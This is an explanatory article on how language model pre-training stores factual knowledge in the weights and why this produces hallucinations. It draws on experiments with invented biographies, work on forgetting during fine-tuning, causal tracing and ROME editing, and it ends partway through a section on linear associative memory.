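# How pre-training stores knowledge in a language model's weights, and how this leads to hallucination

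## What pre-training does, and what memorisation and hallucination are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. This first and longest stage of training is called pre-training. A pre-trained model can usually name the capital of France, even though nobody gave it a list of facts, because storing such facts in its internal numbers helps it predict text. It may also make up a birthday, just as fluently, for someone whose birthday never appeared in its training text. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact.

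### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Common English words mostly take one token each, while other languages need more. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. The collection of text is called the corpus, and current corpora contain trillions or tens of trillions of tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes a corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens, with text collected up to March 2026.

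In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model answers questions through the same loop. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next token, and after "Charles" is appended, "Darwin" is too. In a closed-book question, the model has no search engine or supplied document and must answer from its weights alone, and no step in the loop checks the answer against a record of facts.

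Pre-training has the model predict each next token in existing text and scores the prediction by its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the corpus. The same formula applies to every kind of knowledge. Among Jurafsky and Martin's example sentences, one ends with the square root of 4 and another with the name of the writer of *A Room of One's Own*. If the model gives the correct token the same probability in both, the loss is the same.

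### Inside the network

The model's adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights, and they hold everything it has learned. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per parameter, so its weights cannot hold all of the text. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes training as lossy compression, a process that determines which information is kept in the weights.

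Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position, and each layer in turn reads that vector and adds to it. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), an American engineering college, explain that attention moves information from one token's vector into another's, and that the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

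According to earlier research summarised by Zucchet and colleagues, a language model answers a question about a person in three steps. Early attention layers combine information from the tokens of the name at the name's last token. The MLP layers there behave like a lookup table with the name as the key, adding what the weights store about that person to the running vector. Late attention layers then select the attribute needed for the answer, such as the person's birthplace.

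### One training step

Suppose the corpus contains one obituary with the birthday of a woman named Marta Kovalenko. For simplicity, assume that only four dates are possible, that each is a single token, and that the model has no information about her and gives every date a score of 0. The network converts scores $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which here gives each date a probability of 0.25. The loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39.

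The gradient tells how fast the loss would rise if each score went up. For softmax with cross-entropy it has a very simple form, which Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, derives: the predicted probability, minus 1 for the true answer and minus 0 for every other. So the gradient is −0.75 on the true date's score and +0.25 on each of the other three. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, by an amount that the learning rate sets. With a learning rate of 1, far larger than anyone uses in practice, one step does this:

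| | True date | Each other date |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Score after | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Probability after | 0.48 | 0.17 |

The loss falls to 0.74. At the second exposure, when the fact appears in the training data again, the gap on the true date is smaller (−0.52), and training raises that date's probability to about 0.65.

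Training can change Marta Kovalenko's scores only by changing the parameters that compute them, and those parameters also compute the scores for every other name. This sharing matters most for hallucination. Ren works out how a training step on one input affects the predictions for another. To a first approximation, the effect is the gap just calculated, multiplied by a measure of how similarly the network treats the two inputs, and then normalised. In an experiment with handwritten digits, one step on a "4" also raised the score for "4" when the network received a "9", which looks similar, but hardly changed the predictions for a "0".

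Names can behave like digits. Suppose a second woman, Olena Kovalenko, is similar enough to Marta that 0.4 of the change to Marta's scores also applies to Olena's. Olena's score for Marta's birthday then rises by 0.3, and her other scores fall by 0.1 each. The probability that Olena has Marta's birthday goes from 0.25 to 0.33, even though the corpus contained nothing about Olena.

This spillover only causes errors for birthdays, but it is useful for many other attributes. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports a test in which models inferred ethnicity from names in Florida and North Carolina records. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash classified surnames missing from the 2010 census list as accurately as it did other names. The established statistical method, which depends on that list, did much worse on the missing surnames. Gemini is least likely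 to have memorised the ethnicities associated with such rare surnames, so it was probably applying a pattern.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied how the same habit does harm. They trained small models on invented people whose surnames predicted attributes such as birthplace, with varying reliability. The stronger the link, the worse standard methods for detecting hallucinations performed, and the less often models trained to say "I don't know" did so when asked about unknown people. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that a learner must rely on such correlations to generalise well, while one that only memorises barely generalises but makes false answers trivial to spot. The proof concerns kernel regression, a much simpler method than a transformer, so it is better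 evidence for the mechanism than for any particular error rate in a commercial model.

### Base models and assistants

The model produced by pre-training is called the base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages for OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Other developers order the stages differently. Jurafsky and Martin describe instruction tuning on hundreds of thousands of questions, answers and other instructions. This is far less text than a pre-training corpus of trillions of tokens, so most of what an assistant can state about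 the world must come from pre-training.

### Memorisation, generalisation and the long tail

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, wrote passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars, and added them to the training data as they continued pre-training OLMo models. One passage contained a sentence that began "Mars, historically known for its centralized sub-planet distribution" and went on to credit a political reform to Zorgon's leadership. A model that completes this sentence exactly shows verbatim memorisation, the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. They also tested a paraphrase, in which Mars was "previously recognized for its focused distribution of sub-planets". If the model still names Zorgon, it shows factual memorisation, which means it has stored the fact and can state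 it in wording it did not see in training.

A language model generalises when it correctly predicts a new case from a pattern it has learned, rather than from a stored example. For instance, it can give "blicked" as the past tense of the invented verb "to blick". A stranger's birthday does not follow from any such pattern. It is an arbitrary fact, meaning one that a reader cannot infer from anything else.

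In the 7-billion-parameter model, each exposure immediately raised the probability of the right completion, especially for the exact wording. The gain then faded as training continued on other text. Ten identical copies of a passage produced larger gains but faster forgetting. With ten paraphrases, the gap between exact and reworded sentences almost disappeared. Chang and colleagues suggest that because the gain from one appearance of a fact mostly fades before the next, models do poorly on the long tail, the many facts that each appear only a few times in a corpus.

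How often a fact appears in the pre-training data predicts recall, meaning whether the model produces the stored fact when a question calls for it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that an OLMo model recalls it correctly.

But a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on new facts one after another. The model stopped giving some of the older facts when questioned, and in 68.8% of those failed answers it gave the newest fact instead. Yet where the training had consisted of repeated statements, the forgotten facts kept about 69% of the log-probability boost from their original training, so much of what the model had learned was still in its weights.

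### Hallucination, calibration and abstention

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Kalai is a computer scientist with a public record, but his birthday evidently appears rarely in the training data.

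Two other kinds of error look similar in a model's output. First, a model may accurately recall false text from its training corpus, such as misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some of these copied errors. Second, a model can misread the text it is given, for instance by attributing to a contract a clause that the contract lacks. Fixing this requires better reading and has little to do with the facts stored in the weights. The birthday error differs from both, because it did not come from any document and the three dates do not agree with one another.

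A model's probabilities can be trusted to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they are true. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Pre-training pushes models towards calibration because false confidence increases their average loss. Suppose a model has no evidence for any of the four dates in the earlier example. If it gives each a probability of 0.25, its average loss is 1.39. If it gives one date 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, its loss is 0.36 when the favoured date is right and 2.30 in the three cases out of four when it is wrong, an average of 1.82. OpenAI's published measurements for GPT-4 are consistent with this, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning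 and less so afterwards.

Calibration does not prevent hallucination. A perfectly calibrated model that gives each of four dates a probability of 0.25 will still be wrong three times out of four if it prints one of them. Kalai and colleagues turn this observation into a lower bound on the errors of base models. A model could avoid the false statement by abstaining, which means answering "I don't know" or otherwise declining to state a fact. But a base model treats such an answer like any other string of tokens, with a probability that depends on what follows that kind of question in the corpus.

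Post-training can raise that probability, but the usual tests give developers little reason to do so. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, which counts an abstention as a failure.

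So a false answer to a closed-book question may mean that the fact never entered the weights, that it faded, or that it is still stored but the question did not bring it out. None of these by itself explains why the model states something false, because a model that lacks a fact or cannot recall it could still say that it does not know.

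## How invented biographies enter the weights

A model that correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography, or its training text may have contained that very question with the answer. The second possibility is hard to rule out when the text comes from the internet. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people. A program generated 100,000 of them, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. It chose the first five at random and independently, so a model can't infer from the name Anya Briar Forger that she comes from Princeton or studied communications. A model that gets such facts right far more often than it could by guessing must have stored them.

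### Reciting a biography and answering questions about it

The program also wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one sentence per attribute, each chosen from about 50 phrasings. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter network with GPT-2's design on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it with the same kinds of questions about the other half. Fine-tuning could teach the model the question format, but the answers about the second half had to come from the biographies.

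In the simplest version of the data, each person had one biography, which the model saw 540 times. It learned these texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half correctly, and more than half of those successes were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, failed too. Varied text made the difference:

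| Training biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, standard sentence order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random sentence order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, standard sentence order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li used probing to find out where the model held the attributes. They froze the trained network, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer, and trained a linear classifier to predict an attribute from the network's final-layer vector at various points in a biography. When each person had one biography, the classifier for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. So the model did not retrieve the employer from the person's name alone. It also needed the birth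 date, city, university and major. In effect, it had learned that whoever was born on that date, in that city, with that degree, works at Meta. This is enough to recite the biography, but a question that gives only the name supplies none of those other cues. When each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in random order, the classifier could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them.

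Next-token prediction doesn't favour the name as a cue. In a text that never changes, the birth date predicts the employer just as well as the name does, and so does the whole string of words before it. Shuffling and rewording the text breaks these other links, leaving the name as the only cue that always works. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang et al., 2026) derives a version of this argument for a one-layer transformer, in which a token receives less attention the more evenly it occurs with many different answers. If a phrase such as "was born in" appears in many people's biographies, it occurs with many cities, so attention moves from the phrase to the name. The paper also repeats the comparison with two newer networks, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, testing them on biographies in wordings they had not seen for that person. The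 models reproduced about 3% of the attributes exactly when trained on one biography per person, and 81% and 83% when trained on five.

Variety can also slow learning, though. For *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny transformers on 100 pairs of tokens, each representing a fact, and placed each pair in one to nine of ten artificial contexts. The more contexts a fact appeared in, the longer the model usually took to learn it at all. But in some versions of the task, when facts appeared in very few contexts, the model could not recall them in a new one, however long it trained. When training was short, an intermediate number of contexts worked best.

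Few people in a real corpus have five biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The original people's biographies had not changed, so the model must have learned from the celebrities to attach attributes to names, and then done the same for everyone. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrities did not have this effect, so the extra text has to resemble the biographies. Whether a model can use a fact about an obscure person thus depends partly on how its corpus describes other people.

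### General statistics, a plateau, then individual facts

Zucchet and colleagues adapted these biographies to track learning during training. Their main model has 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting those that turn tokens into vectors, and by default it learns about 64,000 people. Every biography is newly assembled, with its sentences in random order and the person's name in every sentence. Each attribute has 25 phrasings. For each person, the model trains on 20 of them and is tested on the other 5, so a correct prediction in the test shows that it has memorised the fact.

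This design also makes separate questions unnecessary. Each sentence gives the name and the kind of attribute before the answer, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in", so predicting the next words already amounts to answering a closed-book question. The researchers could measure the loss on the answers at any point in training.

They compared this loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest loss a model can reach using only how common each answer is, with no information about individuals. There are 100 equally likely majors, so such a model gives each a probability of 0.01 and has a loss of −ln 0.01, or 4.61. For the 800 possible birthplaces, the baseline is 6.68. A model can get below the baseline only by using information about particular people.

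The model learned in three phases. In the first, which was very short, it learned the general statistics and its loss fell to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a long time, with accuracy close to zero. Finally, the loss began to fall again as the model learned which attributes belonged to which person. Zucchet and colleagues found the same phases in models with up to 400 million parameters and in a recurrent network, which processes text without attention.

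When Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of people from 4,000 to 256,000, the plateau grew almost in proportion. This is probably because each person appears less often when there are more people. A single biography does not show whether Zhu's degree in statistics is a lasting fact about Zhu or just one draw from the list of majors, so the model needs further examples of Zhu to distinguish the two. Each training step uses 128 biographies, so a given person appears about once every 500 steps with 64,000 people, and about once every 1,000 steps with 128,000. Zucchet and colleagues also consider whether the network is stuck at a saddle point, where the loss surface is almost flat although there are lower points nearby. The near-proportional growth favours the first explanation, but the two are compatible.

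### What changes during the plateau

The network's attention changes during the plateau, even though the loss hardly moves. To answer a question about Zhu's degree, the model has to carry information from the name to the position where it predicts the answer. During training, the error at the answer travels back through the same attention connections and adjusts the weights that contributed to the prediction. If attention is mainly on "holds a degree in", most of the correction goes to how the model processes words that are the same for everybody, and little of it reaches the MLP layers that could store something under Zhu's name.

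Zucchet and colleagues tested this idea by transplanting attention patterns. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it along the way. Then they trained a second model from the same untrained weights, but replaced its attention pattern at every layer with the one a saved copy produced for the same text. The rest of the second model learned as usual. With a copy saved after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. Copies from later in the plateau generally helped more than earlier ones.

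Attention patterns from the start of training, at steps 500 and 1,000, were worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage the model is learning general statistics that depend on the kind of attribute rather than the name, so it gives names little attention. Attention from the answer position to the name then grows throughout the plateau.

The transplant is an intervention, so it is good evidence that unformed attention patterns hold learning back. The evidence for a link to one particular recall circuit is weaker because it consists of observed changes in attention weights, and a high weight on a token does not prove that the network uses the information there.

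### Frequent and rare people

If the plateau ends once the attention patterns have formed, and those patterns work for any name, then a model should be able to learn them from a few people who appear often. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making some people more common than others. The person ranked $i$ appeared with a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so everyone is equally common at $\alpha = 0$, and the top-ranked people make up a larger share as $\alpha$ increases. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. With 64,000 people and an $\alpha$ of 0.7, the most common tenth account for nearly half of all biographies.

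At that setting, the rarest person appears about a third as often as with even data, and the model learns rare people last. Uneven data therefore speed up the second phase, the plateau, but slow down the third. Which effect matters more depends on the training budget. When training was short or the population large, the plateau took up much of the time, and more uneven data left the model with more knowledge at the end. Data that were too uneven did harm, probably because the model overfitted to a small group.

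Changing the mixture partway through training gave better results than any fixed mixture. The model trained first on a subset of people and then on everybody equally. With 128,000 people, it recalled 94.9% of attributes by the end. When the same amount of training covered only 83,000 people, the model recalled 97.7% of their attributes, or only 63.3% of the attributes of the whole population. Training on frequent people builds the recall machinery that the model then uses for rare people, which also helps explain why celebrities helped Allen-Zhu and Li's model. The explanation is only partial because their ordinary people each had a single fixed biography, while this experiment kept generating new ones.

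### Confident answers about people the model never met

Throughout training, Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in its data. For these people, the model should predict the general distribution, which gives the baseline loss. Soon after the plateau, as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline.

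A loss above the baseline means misplaced confidence, like giving one of four equally likely dates a probability of 0.7 in the earlier example. If the model must output its most probable answer, it names a specific major for someone it has no information about.

The same mechanism can produce both effects. During the plateau, the model gives the same distribution of answers for every name, so it is calibrated but can't recall facts about any individual. To become more accurate about people in its training data, its answers must depend strongly on the name. But the attention that processes names and the MLP layers that look them up also operate on new names. An MLP layer computes an output for any vector it receives, and nothing in its design makes that output blank when no stored name matches. A new name may partly match stored ones, as Olena Kovalenko's matched Marta's, and this can push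 the model strongly towards an attribute that belongs to someone else.

Training in this experiment also did little to discourage such guesses. Everyone in the data appeared repeatedly, so after the first few appearances confident predictions lowered the loss. The strangers never appeared in training, so the model was never penalised for errors about them. A real corpus, however, constantly introduces names that the model has not seen, and a confident wrong guess about any of them raises the loss. This should restrain overconfidence, which is one reason to be careful about applying the result to commercial models. Zucchet and colleagues found that their measurements hardly changed when they gradually added people to the population, but these people also appeared repeatedly, unlike the many people whom a web corpus mentions once.

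The model still gave its most probable answer a lower probability on average for people outside its training data than for people in it, and spread the rest more widely. A detector could use this difference, but the averages do not show how many individual cases it would get right. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the difference shrinks as a layer of fixed size stores more people, because the vectors for their names then lie closer together.

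### Teaching the model about new people

This overconfidence also makes the model harder to update. Zucchet and colleagues took the model that had learned biographies of 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on biographies of new people only. It initially gave confident wrong answers about the new people, so the first corrections were large. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people had collapsed, and it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

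The attention patterns barely changed during this collapse, so the researchers suspected that the MLP layers caused it. They trained a single small MLP, with no attention, to match 8,192 random keys with values. When they then taught it new pairs, it showed the same kind of forgetting. Fine-tuning on people who were already in the training data but rare raised accuracy on 120,000 such people from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the sudden collapse.

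Zucchet and colleagues described the old memories as corrupted, but a later paper that Zucchet co-wrote revises this. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues divided the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. In pre-training, one group of people had answers from the first half and another group had answers from the second. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of the first group collapsed, then partly returned, although none of these people appeared in the fine-tuning data, and finally declined slowly.

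A fact that comes back without further training must have survived. Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to what the new facts have in common. The model first learns from the new data that answers now come from the second half. Because the network represents all questions about birthplaces, for example, in a similar way, learning this also shifts its internal vectors for the old people, all in the same direction. Answers from the second half then score higher than the first group's correct answers, even though the differences between individual people remain largely intact. Later the model has to learn which new person has which answer. The network rescales its vectors to a fixed length, so a large common shift leaves little room for those individual differences, and training reverses much of the shift. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact build up and cause the slow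 decline. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the scores of the possible answers, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

A similar pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, an open model pre-trained on ordinary text. After fine-tuning on invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, the model lost many facts it had known before, then recovered some of them. After fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers, it did not recover the facts it had lost. The kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training did not undo it. In both cases, removing one direction from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the lost facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* also suggests that the model loses access to facts. After a series of updates had made its model fail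 on earlier facts, the model still answered 77.4% of questions correctly when the prompt stated the relevant fact.

Some of the 2025 collapse may have been real erasure. When Palit and colleagues gave the new people answers from both halves, a setup closer to the 2025 experiment, they saw slow, steady forgetting from the start.

### Invented facts in a real training run

Most of these models were trained only on biographies. Chang and colleagues had already studied how models learn new facts in ordinary pre-training, using the invented passages about Mars and other subjects. They took copies of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved after roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training. They resumed training each copy on the original corpus and inserted an invented passage either once or ten times, 100 steps apart. They then tested the models on exact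 sentences from the passages, paraphrases, and sentences that combined information from different parts of a passage. Performance on the combined sentences improved least after each exposure, but those gains generally faded more slowly.

In the 7-billion-parameter models, the probability of the right answer rose soon after each exposure, with no plateau. This does not contradict the biography experiments, because a model that has read 170 billion tokens has probably already formed its recall circuits and only has to store the new fact. The copy of the smaller model with the least pre-training learned much less steadily, so Chang and colleagues suggested that a model needs a certain amount of pre-training before it can learn facts reliably. Similarly, when Zucchet and colleagues trained their model on one group of people after another, new groups became easier to learn as training went on.

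Larger models gained more from each exposure, but a given model gained about as much from an exposure late in training as from one early on. By this account, a bigger corpus improves a model's knowledge because it contains more facts and repeats them more often.

Chang and colleagues also measured how fast the gains fade. They calculated the share of the highest gain, $R$, that was still present $t$ steps after the peak following the last exposure. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

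$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

After the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle stage saw ten identical copies, $a$ was about 0.25 for exact sentences, so each tenfold increase in steps erased a quarter of the original gain. If the full gain remains after one step, a line with this slope reaches zero after 10,000 steps. With ten paraphrases, $a$ was 0.21 and the line takes over 50,000 steps to reach zero, so rewording helps a model keep a fact as well as use it.

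Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" from such lines. If a fact returns before its last gain has disappeared, the gains add up until the model can state it. If the interval is longer, each exposure starts from nothing, and further training at that rate will never teach the fact. Their explanation for the long tail depends on this threshold, but they extrapolated it from invented passages and expect it to vary between kinds of facts. The threshold also depends on how training is set up. When they cut the number of sequences per step from 2,048 to 128, forgetting became faster, and the estimated time until a gain vanished fell by a factor of dozens.

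Forgetting in OLMo was still much milder than the collapse in the biography model. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change in the data. OLMo continued training on its usual mixture with a few additions, whereas their model's training data suddenly switched to only biographies of new people.

A change of data may also explain a disagreement over whether models learn less well later in pre-training. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the same invented passages and also started from saved copies of OLMo, but found that later copies learned less from the passages and lost more of their general abilities. Kim and colleagues trace this to the MLP layers, whose output is a weighted sum of many stored vectors. As pre-training goes on, a model puts most of the weight on fewer of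 these vectors, so new facts are more likely to overwrite vectors already in use. When the researchers made the less-used vectors more active, the model learned more and forgot less, although it did not match an earlier copy with a similar spread of weights.

They switched the models to biomedical abstracts in batches of 128, whereas Chang and colleagues continued with the original corpus in batches of 2,048. Both results could therefore be right. A model late in pre-training may learn a new fact from its usual mix of text as well as an earlier one does, yet adapt less well when the subject of that text changes.

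## Where the fact about the Space Needle is held

The biography experiments suggest that the MLP layers are where a name brings up facts, but most of them used small networks trained on little besides biographies. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where this happens in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, trained on ordinary text. They gave it sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". Then they damaged the computation and checked which repairs brought the answer back, a method they call causal tracing.

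### Damaging a sentence and repairing it

The researchers first run the model on the sentence normally and record the vector at every token after every layer. They call this the clean run. Next they run the sentence again, but add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the network will probably get the city wrong. Finally, they repeat this corrupted run, but at one token and one layer they put back the vector from the clean run and let the network compute everything after that point as usual. The sentence has seven tokens and the model has 48 layers, so there are 336 places to try. If restoring one vector makes "Seattle" likely again, that vector carried information the answer depends on.

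In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran a similar sentence through GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Meng and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a vector in the last layers at the final token helped, as expected, since the network computes its prediction from there. More surprisingly, restoring a single vector much earlier in the network, around layer 15 at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle"), recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss.

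The researchers also restored the outputs of the attention and MLP layers separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. But they had to restore ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's MLP output did almost nothing. So even in this first study, the information built up over several layers.

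They also restored an early vector while keeping the outputs of the later MLP layers at that token fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then no longer helped. A clean early vector for "Space Needle" therefore helps only if the later MLP layers can process it, as we would expect if those layers supply the fact.

For some names, the decisive token was instead at the start of the name. It was "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric and "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player. In another trace, no part of a musician's name had much effect. The model seemed to use the word "performing" in the prompt to guess that the musician played the piano.

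### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Causal tracing finds information in the vectors of a particular run, not in the weights, so Meng and colleagues then changed some weights. They chose the second weight matrix of the MLP at layer 18 and treated it as a store of keys and values. The key for the Space Needle was the layer's average internal activity at the last token of the name, when the name followed various short stretches of random text. The value was an output vector that they searched for, one that would make the model complete the sentence with "Paris" while hardly changing how it continued "Space Needle is a". They then altered the matrix so that this key produced this value, with as little effect on other keys as possible. The method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing.

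They tested the method on 7,500 false statements. After each edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the original answer, the model preferred that answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also taught the model the false answers, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

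An edit could affect what the model wrote even when the prompt was not about the edited fact. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include "the stunning Loch Lomond". After an edit that made Frankfurt the musician Garth Knox's birthplace, it added a degree from the university there and a doctorate from Tübingen. The researchers had changed only one association in each case, and the model fluently added further falsehoods that fitted it. The edits also worked in only one direction, so linking the Space Needle to a city did not link that city to the Space Needle.

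### Keys, values and attributes

The idea of an MLP layer as a key–value store is older than ROME. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, and each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both learned in training. The dot product measures how well $x$ matches the key. In the simplest version, the function $f$ sets negative matches to zero. The layer then adds up the values, each weighted by its match.

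In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined these pairs in a 16-layer model with 4,096 pairs per layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the training passages that matched each one best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key matched passages about television shows, and another matched text ending in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

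The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next token was the same as the token that followed its key's best-matching passage at most 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times better than chance, but it is little evidence of a table with one fact per row. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single pair. Meng and colleagues' version of the idea fits these results better, because their key is a pattern of activity across all the neurons in a layer. Still, the individual pairs do carry meaning. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's vectors into understandable parts.

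Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall the fact needed to complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They converted the vector at the subject's last token into scores for vocabulary tokens and examined the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, these included "football", "NFL" and "retired". The share of the 50 tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30%. The researchers call this step enrichment. It adds many attributes of the subject to the vector, whether or not they are needed to complete the sentence.

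The rest of the sentence determines which attribute the model needs. Geva and colleagues blocked attention at different depths and found that information from words such as "is owned by" reaches the final position first, and information from the subject follows in higher layers. Attention then extracts the attribute. In 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output at the final position already had the model's eventual answer as its top token. That answer had ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was selecting it from many alternatives. In 30.2% of these extractions, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, which suggests that some facts are stored outside the MLP layers.

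*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which an MLP layer adds "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" at the token "Jordan". According to the paper, though, real networks represent far more features than they have neurons, so each feature has to share neurons with many others.

### A linear memory worked by hand

A linear associative memory is the simplest system in which stored facts share space like this. According to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026), Kohonen defined it in 1972 as a sum of outer products. The outer product $v k^\top$ of a value and a key is a table with the entry $v_a k_b$ in row $a$ and column $b$. Adding the tables for all pairs gives a single matrix $W$, and multiplying it by a query $q$ reads the memory:

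$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad Wq = \sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\, v_i$$

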